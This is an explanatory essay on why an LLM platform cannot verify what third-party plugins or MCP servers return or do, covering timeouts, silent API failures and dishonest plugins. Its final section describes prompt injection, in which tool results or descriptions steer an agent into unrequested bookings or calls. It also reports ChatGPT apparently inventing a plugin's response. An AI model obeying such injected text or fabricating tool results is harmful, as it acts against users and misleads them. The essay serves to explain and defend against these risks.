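# When a language model's platform cannot verify what a plugin returns or does

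## What happens when a model calls a plugin, and what does the model see?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up today's air fares or buy a ticket by itself, so the companies that offer such models connect them to plugins. A plugin is a service, usually run by a third party, that a model can call. The word covers the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, the GPT actions that followed them, today's apps, and the servers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The platform is the operator and the software that run the model, forward its calls to plugins and return the results. The harness is the part of that software, outside the model, that executes tool calls and controls what reaches the model. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, in which the model chooses calls and reads their results until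 it stops.

A plugin call has two outcomes. The response is what the plugin sends back, and the effect is what the call changed in the world, whether or not the response reports it. A plugin can return "booked" when no booking exists, or make a booking but have its response never arrive. The platform receives the response but usually cannot observe the effect.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins in March 2023. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes the original design, in which a plugin had a manifest containing its description and an API specification listing the addresses the platform could call and the data each one expected. OpenAI later turned plugins into actions, which have a similar structure and belong to GPTs, its customised versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted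 it, according to *Le protocole MCP (Model Context Protocol), norme open source régissant les interactions*, on the French site Developpez.com. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the MCP development kits above 400 million a month, which is a fair sign that developers have settled on the standard but a poor measure of how many people use plugins. With the MCP Apps extension, which Model Context Protocol (2026) included in its plans for this year's release, a plugin can also supply an interactive panel that the chat application displays in a sandboxed frame. The working part of a plugin still mostly runs on a computer that the platform does not operate, as it did in 2023.

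### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a flight from Chicago to Lisbon on 3 May. The assistant has a travel plugin with one function for searching and another for booking. The search returns a fare of $420, and the user agrees to it. The model then sends a booking request, the plugin returns a reference number, and the model tells the user that the flight is booked.

| Step | Who controls it | Who can observe it |
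|---|---|---|
| The plugin's description enters the model's context | The plugin's developer writes it; the platform decides whether to load it | Developer, platform, model |
| The model writes a structured request | The model | Model, platform; the user, if the platform displays it |
| The harness sends the request | The platform | Platform, plugin operator |
| The service acts | The plugin operator, and any airline or payment firm behind it | The operator and those firms |
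| A response returns | The operator writes it; the harness decides what to pass on | Operator and platform; the model reads only what the harness passes on |
| The model answers the user | The model | Model, platform, user |

A model's context is the text it works from when it produces its next words. For a ChatGPT plugin, the platform put the developer's description there before the user made any request. Iqbal and colleagues reproduce the manifest of the travel site Kayak, which had one field describing the plugin to the model and another describing it to people. Kayak's two texts were the same, but the format did not require this. Under MCP, the harness requests this material with a `tools/list` message and receives each function's name, a description, a schema for its inputs and, optionally, a schema for its outputs. A schema formally specifies which fields a message has and what type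 of value goes in each. The list may also carry annotations, such as a mark that a function only reads data. The Model Context Protocol schema reference classes every annotation as a hint that is not guaranteed to describe the function faithfully, so a dishonest developer can supply a false one.

To call a plugin, the model writes out the name of a function and a set of arguments, and the harness sends the request. In OpenAI's function-calling guide, which covers the same mechanism for developers who build their own tools, the model suggests an action and the developer's code carries it out. The request need not match the user's words exactly. Under Kayak's specification, the plugin would approximate the departure point if the request left it out, and OpenAI's platform could add details the user had never typed, such as their country and state.

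Since July 2026, MCP has had no sessions, so the protocol itself does not link one request to the next. A plugin that needs such a link returns a handle, an identifier that the model copies into its next call. For example, the search might return "$420" and an offer number, and the booking request would contain only the offer number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these calls, recommends handles with no readable internal structure, for sensible security reasons. But then only the plugin's own records connect the $420 on the user's screen to the offer that the number retrieves.

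The platform can ask the user for confirmation before it sends a request. The specification recommends this for sensitive operations, and also recommends displaying the inputs so that the user can catch data that should not be sent. A plugin can also pause a call and send back a question, such as whether the user accepts the cost. These prompts give the user control over what the platform sends, but they come too early to establish what the service then does with it.

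The service now acts on its own server, perhaps passing the order to an airline and the card number to a payment firm, and the platform cannot see this. The plugin also gets limited information, by design. In MCP terms, the plugin is a server, and the harness consists of a host and one client for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server gets only the information it needs. This protects the user's privacy. But because the plugin operator lacks the full conversation and the platform cannot see what the service did, neither can compare the booking with what the user asked for.

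The response then passes through the harness, which may shorten it. In what OpenAI calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, then processes and reduces their results before the model gets an answer. If the program picks the lowest of fifty fares, the model may see "$420" but not the line beneath it that restricts the fare to residents of Portugal.

### Price, booking and side effects

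The user in the example has three separate things to worry about:

- Is the quoted price true?
- Did the booking take effect?
- Did the plugin do only what was asked?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The booking may fail even if the fare is correct. Even if the booking goes through at $420, the plugin may also have enrolled the user in a paid loyalty scheme or sold their passport number.

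Some notation helps to keep them apart. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as a tuple (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action the agent sends, *r* is the response, *S* is the true state of the world before the call and *S′* is the true state after it. They define a tool as atomic if and only if

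*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change from one state to the other. A call to an atomic tool visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Their complaint is that earlier work on tool-using models took this for granted, treating *r* as a reliable report of *S′*, while real services break the assumption routinely: replies time out after the work is done, and compound operations stop halfway. They call the two paths the response channel and the effect channel.

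For the search, the interesting relation is between *r* and *S*. Looking up a fare should change nothing, so *S′* = *S* as far as the user cares, and the price is true if *r* describes a fare that the airline is really offering. (At that moment, anyway. A quote can be true at noon and out of date by the time the user has found a credit card.)

For the booking, what matters is *S′*. A postcondition is a statement about the world that must be true if an action took full effect, and Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues treat it as a function *C*(*S′*) that equals 1 when all the expected effects are in place and 0 otherwise. For the flight it might be:

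*C*(*S′*) = [a reservation exists] ∧ [it is for this passenger] ∧ [it is for Chicago to Lisbon on 3 May] ∧ [the total is $420]

Someone who knows about air travel has to write the postcondition, because it can't be derived from the request alone. Every clause can hold even if the plugin has also charged the card a second time under another name or passed the user's details to an advertiser. To establish that the plugin did only what was asked, one would also need a statement that nothing else in *S′* changed except what the booking required. That statement covers far more than the postcondition does, including much that neither the user nor the platform can inspect.

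Three more terms describe how a plugin call, or an agent's account of it, can go wrong. A silent failure is a response that looks successful but does not answer the request or does not match what the plugin did, such as a reference number for a reservation that the airline never received. False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the recorded state shows that it is not. An agent can make this mistake by reading that reference number and announcing "your flight is booked", or by misreading an accurate error message. Fabrication is a specific value that an agent asserts without support from any tool result, or that it derives from faulty data. Examples are a departure gate that appears in no response and a trip budget calculated from a wrong fare.

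The remedies involve two more terms. An invariant is a relation between results that holds for every correctly working service. For example, a search limited to non-stop flights should never return a flight that the same search without the limit leaves out, assuming that both use the same fares and return complete lists. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out repeated copies only once, so retrying a flight booking does not buy a second ticket.

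### What a result contains

MCP names its versions by date, and the one in force is 2026-07-28, which Model Context Protocol (2026) released on that day. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. Under the current version, a response to the booking request could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
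  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Booked. Reference QX7P2M. Total $420." }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "status": "confirmed", "reference": "QX7P2M", "total_usd": 420
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `content` field holds material for the model to read, usually text, though it can also include images, audio and links to files. `structuredContent` holds data in a form that ordinary software can process. `resultType` shows whether the exchange is finished ("complete") or the plugin needs more input first ("input_required"). `isError`, which is set by the plugin's own code, indicates whether the call ended in an error.

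That last field is optional. If a plugin leaves it out, the client treats the call as successful. So if a developer never thought about failure, the client will treat the plugin's failed calls as successful too.

A plugin call can also succeed at one layer and fail at another. An HTTP status code, the number with which a web server classifies its handling of a request, concerns only the delivery of the message. A code of 200 means the server reports that it handled the request successfully. Within the message, MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a function that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. A tool execution error arrives as a normal result with `isError` set to true, and its `resultType` is still "complete". So a booking can be refused even though the web exchange succeeded. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe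 a more troublesome case, in which a compound operation partly succeeds and returns status 200 with partial data or no sign of an error.

What the model learns about an error depends on the harness. The specification recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. For protocol errors, it permits this but does not recommend it. Some errors come from the harness rather than the plugin. If the harness stops waiting after thirty seconds, it generates the error message itself, and that message does not show whether the airline issued a ticket. The Model Context Protocol base specification asks implementers to make such local errors distinguishable from errors that the other side sent.

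If a plugin declares an output schema, its structured results must conform to it, and clients should check that they do. The July release also lets developers use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the notation in which they write these schemas, according to the Model Context Protocol change list. A strict schema for the flight plugin could require the status to be one of four permitted words, the reference to have six characters and the total to be a positive number below 20,000. It would catch many accidental errors, such as an empty reference or a total that arrived as the word "unavailable".

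A schema check would not reject a false price. It tests only the message, and the message above is the same string of characters whether or not a seat is available. The message would still pass if 420 were changed to 390. The plugin's developer also writes both the schema and the code that fills it in, so conformity shows only that the two agree. A server can attach to each result the name of the software that produced it, but that name is self-reported, and the protocol does not verify it.

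### The model's limits and the platform's

The model's own limitations explain only part of why it cannot verify a plugin's response. The model receives only the text, images or recordings that the harness passes to it. It has no connection to the plugin and no independent record of what arrived. If the harness drops the status code or trims the response, the model cannot recover what was lost. A more capable model will make better use of what it receives. It may notice that $420 is suspiciously cheap for a transatlantic flight in May, and suggest another search. But it cannot tell from the word "confirmed" whether the airline's database contains the booking, because the plugin could return the same word either way.

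The platform has more information. It has the exact message, the time it took to arrive and the address it came from, and it can log all of these, as the specification recommends. But it cannot see inside the service, because it does not run it. A perfect log would show that the plugin returned "Total $420", but not whether the card was charged $420. Plugins that run as local programs on the user's machine are an exception, because someone could in principle read the code and watch it work. For a travel plugin this would help little, because the local program would only pass the request on to a remote booking system.

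The platform can, however, check further by calling a function that retrieves the reservation, querying the airline directly, or searching the user's mailbox for a receipt, provided that the necessary function exists and the platform has permission to use it. The model can propose any of these checks, but it can carry them out only through the functions the harness offers. The source also matters, because the travel plugin's operator may repeat the same mistake in a second response, while the airline keeps its own records.

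## How can a call to an honest service go wrong without the caller being told?

A platform can be wrong about whether a ticket exists even when the travel plugin is honest and competently built. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues count a call as atomic only if the response *r* faithfully reports the change from *S* to *S′*. They describe four ways in which ordinary services fail to meet this condition without bad faith.

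In a timeout after dispatch, the harness stops waiting for a reply although the service has started or even finished the work.

An agent that checks whether its action succeeded can still be misled if the service is slow to show the change. Many large services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another. In these "eventually consistent" systems, every copy will in the end return the latest value if nobody makes further changes, but a read straight after a write may return the old one. The definition sets no limit on how long this delay can last. An assistant that books a flight and immediately opens the list of reservations may find it empty, either because the booking failed or because it hasn't reached that copy yet. The assistant can't tell which from the list, and may buy a second ticket.

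In a partial success, the plugin might reserve the outbound flight of a return trip, take the payment and then fail to reserve the flight home. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice whose row exists in a spreadsheet but lacks some required fields. A check that tests only whether the row exists will pass.

In a stale conflict, somebody else changes the world between the agent's last check and its action. For example, another customer takes the last $420 seat while the user is still deciding. This case does not fit the definition of a non-atomic call well, because if the airline refuses the booking and gives the reason, its response is accurate and only the agent's information about *S* was out of date. It becomes a silent failure if the service hides the conflict, for example by selling the user a seat at the next fare up.

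The word "atomic" may also confuse readers who know it from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, used it to mean "all or nothing": a transaction takes full effect or has no effect. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call their definition consistent with the database one, but theirs puts a requirement on the report, while Gray's concerns only the effect. If an airline processes a booking as an all-or-nothing transaction and the network loses the reply, the call is atomic for Gray but not for them. A plugin that books one flight out of two and reports exactly that has described *S* → *S′* faithfully, though a database engineer would not call the operation atomic. Better transaction handling at the airline would therefore prevent partial success but not timeouts.

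The list of four omits a common case, in which a service accepts a request but only puts it in a queue. The web has a status code for this, 202 or "Accepted", which doesn't indicate whether the request will succeed. But a plugin might instead return an ordinary 200 with a reference number for the request, which a model could easily mistake for a reservation number. Under MCP the result could even be marked "complete", since the exchange of messages is complete. If the airline declines the card an hour later, the conversation may have ended long before.

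It is unclear how often any of this happens to real plugins. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues injected the four faults into a simulator, with timeouts at rates they chose (5%, 20% or 35% of cases).

### What to infer from a timeout

An example with invented figures shows why retrying after a timeout, though natural, is a bad way to handle bookings. Suppose the network loses 2% of requests on the way out and 3% of replies on the way back.

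The harness then hears nothing in two situations. Either the request never arrived, with probability 0.02, or it arrived, the airline issued the ticket and the reply disappeared, with probability 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0294. Together these make 0.0494, so

P(booked | no reply) = 0.0294 / 0.0494 ≈ 0.60.

A booking that timed out has probably gone through. Now suppose that the harness reacts to every timeout with one blind retry, that is, it sends the request again without checking anything first. Out of 10,000 bookings:

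| What happened to the original request | Number | Result of one blind retry |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | 200 | 196 booked once, 4 still not booked |
| The network lost the reply | 294 | 288 booked twice, 6 booked once |
| The reply arrived | 9,506 | No retry |

So the retry policy gets tickets for 196 travellers who would otherwise have none, but sells 288 others a second ticket. Never retrying leaves 200 people without a ticket and 294 with a ticket they don't know about.

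With a request loss rate *p* and a reply loss rate *q*, the fraction of timeouts in which the booking was completed is (1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). When both rates are small, this fraction depends almost entirely on their ratio. Making the network a hundred times more reliable in both directions would make timeouts very rare, but the booking would still have been completed in about 60% of them.

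The calculation assumes that losses are independent, that the airline carries out every request it receives, that the harness waits long enough for a missing reply to mean a lost message rather than a slow one, and that the retry carries no idempotency key. If the airline's server also crashes before acting on 1% of the requests it receives, the share of timed-out bookings that went through drops to about 49%. If instead 2% of the replies that aren't lost arrive after the harness has stopped waiting, the share rises to about 71%. A platform could measure its own share by checking a day later how many of its timed-out bookings went through.

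The caller can't tell from the silence which case applies. Gray said in an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, that if both computers and the lines between them can fail, one machine can't determine whether the other has crashed or is only unreachable. In his example, two working machines lose their connection, each treats the other as down, each takes charge and hands out $10, and their databases diverge.

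### The Two Generals problem

The coordinated attack problem shows that no scheme in which each side confirms the other's messages can be guaranteed to make both sides sure. *Common knowledge revisited* credits Gray with introducing the problem in 1978.

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. General A sends word to attack at dawn. Even if the message reaches General B, A does not know that it did, so he dares not attack. B therefore sends a confirmation, but he does not know whether it arrived and has reason to fear that A will stay in camp. If A then acknowledges the confirmation, he will not know whether B received the acknowledgment.

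No exchange of messages can end this. Suppose one could, and take the version that needs the fewest deliveries. Its last message may get lost. The sender can't tell whether it did, so he attacks either way. Since the scheme never lets a general attack alone, the recipient must then attack even if the message never reaches him. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme used the fewest deliveries. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the generals attack without having communicated. They can't do that, because neither had a plan to attack at the start.

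Halpern and Moses restated the result in terms of knowledge in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that under any correct protocol for the problem, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also proved that where delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives a version that is directly relevant to plugin calls. When delivery is unreliable in this way, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived.

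It's easy to read too much into this. The theorem does not imply that a platform can never know whether a booking exists. Consider what each party knows after a successful booking:

- The airline knows that the ticket exists, because it issued it.
- If an honest confirmation arrives, the platform knows it too.
- If the platform acknowledges the confirmation and the acknowledgement arrives, the airline knows that the platform knows.

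The series continues, and the theorem rules out ever reaching its end. But the user only needs the platform to know. The generals need the whole infinite series because attacking alone is a disaster, while an airline can hold a seat quite happily without knowing whether the platform has heard about it. A single honest confirmation settles the user's question, at least as of the moment when the airline sent it. (The airline may still cancel the flight.)

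No protocol can guarantee that the confirmation will arrive, since the network might lose every copy, but in practice the remaining doubt can be very small. The platform can safely repeat a query about whether the reservation exists, though not the booking request itself. If it asks up to three times, and each attempt fails independently at the rates assumed above, all three fail with probability 0.0494³, or about once in 8,300 cases.

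### Where the confirmation has to come from

A confirmation is worth much less when it comes from the wrong part of a system. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a paper from the early 1980s, Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that many checks on whether something worked can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends, however reliable the machinery in between.

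Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The file goes from a disk into a program, across a network, into a second program and onto a second disk. The first disk may return bad data, either program may make a copying mistake, the network may lose or alter part of the file, or either machine may crash halfway. A perfect network would prevent only the loss or alteration of data in transit. So the receiving program should read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the whole file) and send it to the origin. The origin should declare success only if this matches the checksum of the original. Once the programs do this, a more reliable network saves some retries but doesn't make the result more correct.

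Saltzer and colleagues saw data get corrupted without warning on a network at MIT. The network verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the machines that pass data from one local network to the next. Programmers took this to mean that transmission was reliable, but the checksums didn't protect data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one buffer to another. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

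A status code of 200 is only a partial check, and so is a response that conforms to its schema. Each covers one stretch of the route between the model and the airline's records. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent back an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. According to Saltzer and colleagues, this was never very helpful to applications, because it didn't show whether the target had acted on the message. Only the target application could confirm that, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't." For the flight to Lisbon, the target application is the airline's reservation system, and the plugin is one more gateway on the way to it.

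According to the same paper, a receipt for a queued request is sometimes enough if the receiving computer accepts responsibility for the action when it accepts the message. The receipt may not be enough if the application might still fail or refuse, or if the action should go ahead only when another action elsewhere succeeds. A holiday booking has both problems, since the airline may decline the card and the user may not want the flight without the hotel. The second problem is close to the generals' predicament. Saltzer and colleagues point to the two-phase commit for it, a more elaborate exchange in which every party reports that it is ready before any of them acts.

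They also explain why the network can't be relied on to catch a double booking. It can discard duplicates that it created itself, but when an application sends its request again, the network treats the two as different messages and delivers both. Their example is a person at a remote terminal who gets no response and logs in a second time.

This is design advice, a weaker claim than the generals' theorem. It still allows for schema checks and reliable connections, which catch many errors early and with little effort. It also assumes that the application at the far end reports honestly.

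### Searches that return the wrong data

Unlike a timeout, a search can go wrong without producing an error. Researchers have measured this in real services, and most of the failures they found begin with a small mistake by the caller, such as a misspelled filter, that the service ignores without reporting it.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs before building a defence against the problem. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and many plugins do little more than call one. They sent each API a search without a filter, the same search with a filter as documented, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. For example, the correct way to search for human genes in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology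 Information (NCBI) is to put `human[orgn]` inside the search term. A plausible wrong guess is to add a separate parameter, `organism=human`.

Ten of the 15 APIs answered at least one wrong name with status 200, no warning, and exactly the count that they gave with no filter at all. They had read the parameters they recognised and thrown away the rest. The size of the error depends on how much work the missing filter would have done:

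| API | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemistry) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search (software) | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 2 |

The 691 is the most striking number here, but it may be the least worrying, because a chemist might well question three million results. Few people would question 18,185 wildlife observations when the correct count was 11,212.

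Dip and colleagues found two more faults of this kind. Three APIs (Europe PMC, GitHub search and iNaturalist) dropped a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. In five probes of each, the inflated counts were 1.1 to 40 times the correct count. When asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of the 14 testable APIs returned a shorter page with status 200 and no error. A caller that asks for 1,000 records and gets 100 can't tell whether only 100 exist unless the response gives a total and the caller compares it with the number received.

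Altogether, 11 of the 15 APIs silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake by the caller. The share of calls that go wrong may be different, because it depends on how often callers make such mistakes. One of the other four APIs, Semantic Scholar, limited the researchers' requests, so they tested it only for misnamed filters, and it may have silent failures they didn't test for. All 15 are research databases, and the APIs of airlines and shops may be better or worse.

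### What makes a service fail silently?

API designers distinguish strict handling, in which a service rejects input that it does not understand, from lenient handling, in which it ignores it. Lenient handling spares a sloppy client an error message, which is a reasonable courtesy if a programmer is going to look at the output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tried to predict which kind of handling a caller will meet. They begin with four searches on a commercial service that finds people by job and company size. All four returned status 200 with no error:

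| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

The service labels vice presidents only as `vp`, so the longer spelling matches nobody, and the result wrongly suggests that mid-sized companies have no vice presidents. The service also requires a comma in the range. It dropped the filter when it received a hyphen, which is why the last two counts are identical. Li and colleagues consider the dropped filter more dangerous than the empty result, because a careful reader may at least question a zero.

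Their test for telling these cases apart generalises the table. For each parameter, they made a basic call without it, a call with a valid value and a call with a slightly altered version of that value. They then compared how many results each call returned and which results were the first five. If the altered call matched the valid one, the service had treated the two values as equivalent. If it matched the basic call, the service had discarded the filter. If only the altered call returned no results, the service had searched for a term it does not use.

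Their proposed explanation is how the developer published the rule. The developer can list the permitted values in a schema, which software can enforce, or describe them in prose, which only a reader can act on. None of the 111 alterations that broke a rule in the schema failed silently, compared with 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose.

That difference is large, but we can learn very little from it about how vendors would treat a bad value that reached them. The researchers reached all 27 vendors through one intermediary, Monid, which checks each request against the schema before forwarding it. Monid itself raised 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached the vendor. The result therefore shows that a checker in front of a service can enforce what the schema contains and nothing else. Li and colleagues make much the same point and attribute the effect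 to the intermediary.

There are other reasons for caution. The authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. The sample contains only read-only services that cost two cents a call or less. The significance test treats the altered calls as independent, although 219 of them came from 71 parameters. A vendor-by-vendor table in the appendix adds up to 64 silent failures rather than the 44 in the main count, perhaps because it still includes unstable services that the authors removed from that count. Three vendors account for 35 of the 64. However, the main count may be too low, because the authors left out 42 parameters that seemed to have no influence on the results even with a valid value, and some of those may be filters that the service always ignores.

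The weakness they identify is widespread. Li and colleagues found that, in 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

Language models also make the kind of mistake that goes unreported. The description of one parameter, for a person's department, gave only one example, "executive", out of at least 18 accepted terms. Twelve models had to search for people such as engineers or human resources staff, and in 88 attempts none of them produced an accepted value. Where a description listed all the accepted terms, the models mostly used them correctly. They failed here because they had no way to know that this vendor files human resources under `hr` and returns nothing for `human_resources`, not because they were careless.

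A car-sales service's description gave the possible conditions as "used or new", though the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models asked for used ones in all 23 attempts and got a page of plausible but wrong results. The service returned what the models had requested. Comparing responses would not expose the error, because the request was already wrong when it reached the service, and only someone who knew what the user wanted could spot it.

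### Information that disappears on the way

Even when a filter works perfectly, the answer can lack something the user needed. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection that connects agents to scientific databases. Either of the two layers between the agent and each database can leave information out: the database's own API, or the wrapper, which is the code that lets a model call that API.

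Some of the paper's examples would matter to a working biologist. BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper removes them, so an agent cannot tell a good genome from a contaminated one. A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, stops at 1,000 rows. ChIP-Atlas files the protein phospho-SMAD3 under plain SMAD3, which erases the chemical modification a researcher may have been asking about. Each of these responses is well formed, and everything in it may be true.

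The audit used a language model to read each database's documentation and suggest possible failures, then ran test queries through an agent. Two members of the audit team checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They attributed 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and only a handful to the agent misreading a complete answer. The most common problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times.

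The 46% comes from test cases that were already suspected failures, so it doesn't measure how often calls to ToolUniverse fail. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportion as typical. They are also inconsistent about how they chose the 15 databases from an initial random sample of 63. One passage describes a random selection, and another describes a selection based on documented candidate failures, which would raise the figure. Their definition of failure is broad enough to include functions that a database offers on its website but not through its API. In those cases, the feature may be missing without any misleading response.

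The three studies disagree about what counts as a failure in the first place. When a search value contained a typo, five of the APIs that Dip and colleagues tested applied it literally and usually found nothing, and they scored this as correct behaviour. Li and colleagues would call a similar empty result a silent failure if the value was a reasonable synonym. Both positions are defensible. A service that finds no flights to "Lisbn" has answered the question as put, and has also left the traveller thinking that nobody flies there. (The total of 11 out of 15 would not change, as it happens, because all five had already failed another probe.)

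All of the studies tested lookups, and none sent a booking, a payment or a message to a live service. This is probably because lookups are cheap to test, while a deliberately botched booking could leave a real seat reserved in somebody's name. Li and colleagues ran their entire campaign for less than $8. The evidence here on ignored filters and shortened pages therefore comes from field measurements, while the evidence on timeouts, half-finished orders and bookings that appear late comes from a simulator and from arithmetic.

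## What can a dishonest or careless plugin do that the platform cannot see?

The operator of a travel plugin can deliberately cause any of the faults that honest plugins have by accident. It can drop a filter, return an empty list or leave a booking half finished, and the platform will receive the same messages either way. It can also do things no honest service would, such as invent a fare.

### ChatGPT's plugin store in 2023

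In the summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT got plugins, Iqbal and colleagues described what could go wrong with them. Their threat model, meaning their assumptions about who might attack and how, starts with the fact that arbitrary third parties write plugins, so a platform has no reason to trust them by default. Plugins also communicate with the model in natural language, which is much less precise than the programming languages that define what ordinary apps do. The researchers also assume that an outsider may hack any of the parties and take over its role, so an honest travel company with a compromised server can do as much harm as a dishonest one.

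The researchers sorted attacks first by the two parties involved (plugin and user, plugin and platform, or two plugins), then by the attacker's goal and method. Either party can be the attacker. A user can flood a plugin with requests until it crashes, and a platform can itself answer a query that the user meant for a plugin. In one test, ChatGPT offered the researchers shoes from Tira, a shop that sells beauty products, with links that didn't work. They concluded that the model had very likely made up the plugin's response, so a false result attributed to a plugin is not always the plugin's fault.

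To find out which attacks were realistic, researchers downloaded the manifests, API specifications and privacy policies of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store and read them by hand. When a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it in ChatGPT and used the suspicious function. They judged that 37 plugins could manipulate users, 35 could harvest user data, 27 could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and 14 could claim every query on a topic.

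Those figures count plugins that could attack. Iqbal and colleagues did not carry out any attacks, and they stress that a risky feature may come from a bug, poor privacy practice or a badly defined interface. For example, they found two plugins called Upskillr with the same code and different developers, but could not tell whether the copy was malicious.

Sometimes the researchers observed a plugin's effect but not its developer's motive. Expedia's plugin description told ChatGPT to use the plugin for any travel query. When the researchers installed it alongside two competing travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. This may have been just pushy marketing, but a traveller comparing fares would have seen only one company's prices. OpenAI replied that the findings posed no security risk to the platform, and the researchers answered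 that users and plugins were at risk too.

GPT actions, apps and MCP servers have since replaced these plugins, so the counts from 2023 don't show how many of today's plugins are risky. The division of labour between platform and plugin has changed much less. Iqbal and colleagues note in the full version of their paper that the platform controls neither the data a plugin sends nor whether the plugin properly carries out a command, and this is still true of a remote MCP server.

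There is little public evidence of attackers among MCP servers either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a search of one registry, mcp.so, for tool descriptions written to steer the model. The search confirmed six cases. Four were demonstrations that the attack works, and the other two could confuse a model about which tool to use. I don't find this very reassuring, because a search of descriptions can't find a plugin that has an accurate description but returns false prices.

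### Four kinds of misconduct in one booking

The notation from the first section (action *a*, response *r*, and *S* and *S′* for the world before and after the call) helps distinguish the things a bad plugin can do.

| Misconduct | In the flight example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False data | The plugin quotes $420 for a seat that the airline sells for $360 | *r* misdescribes *S* |
| Hidden instructions | The search results include text that tells the model to book a hotel too | *r* changes the agent's next *a* |
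| False report of an action | The plugin returns "booked" but has reserved nothing | *r* misdescribes *S′* |
| Unrequested extra | The plugin books the right flight and sells the passport number | *S′* contains a change that *a* did not request |

A plugin can mislead the user about prices even when every fare it lists is real. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a travel plugin that shows the tickets it expects to profit from most instead of the cheapest ones. An outright lie can be more persuasive through a model than on a web page, according to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), because the user hears it in the assistant's authoritative voice. Even one false word can lead an agent to make the wrong decision by itself, as when a server in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) returns "false" instead of "true" for a safety check.

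Hidden instructions work because a model receives data and commands as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, since the instruction arrives through a tool rather than from the user. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes almost exactly the case in the table, in which a tool's result leads the agent to book a specific hotel without the user's consent. The plugin that delivers the instruction may be careless rather than dishonest. In a 2023 blog post, *ChatGPT Plugins*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page, fetched by one plugin, could make ChatGPT call Expedia's plugin and search for flights. MCP has the same problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the protocol's weaknesses that one server's responses can influence calls to another,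 with no record of where the data came from.

A plugin can deceive the platform most easily by reporting an action it didn't take. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a plugin can ignore a command, and that a door-lock plugin that did so could expose its user to burglary. If the plugin also returns "locked", the platform receives the same message as it would if the door were locked.

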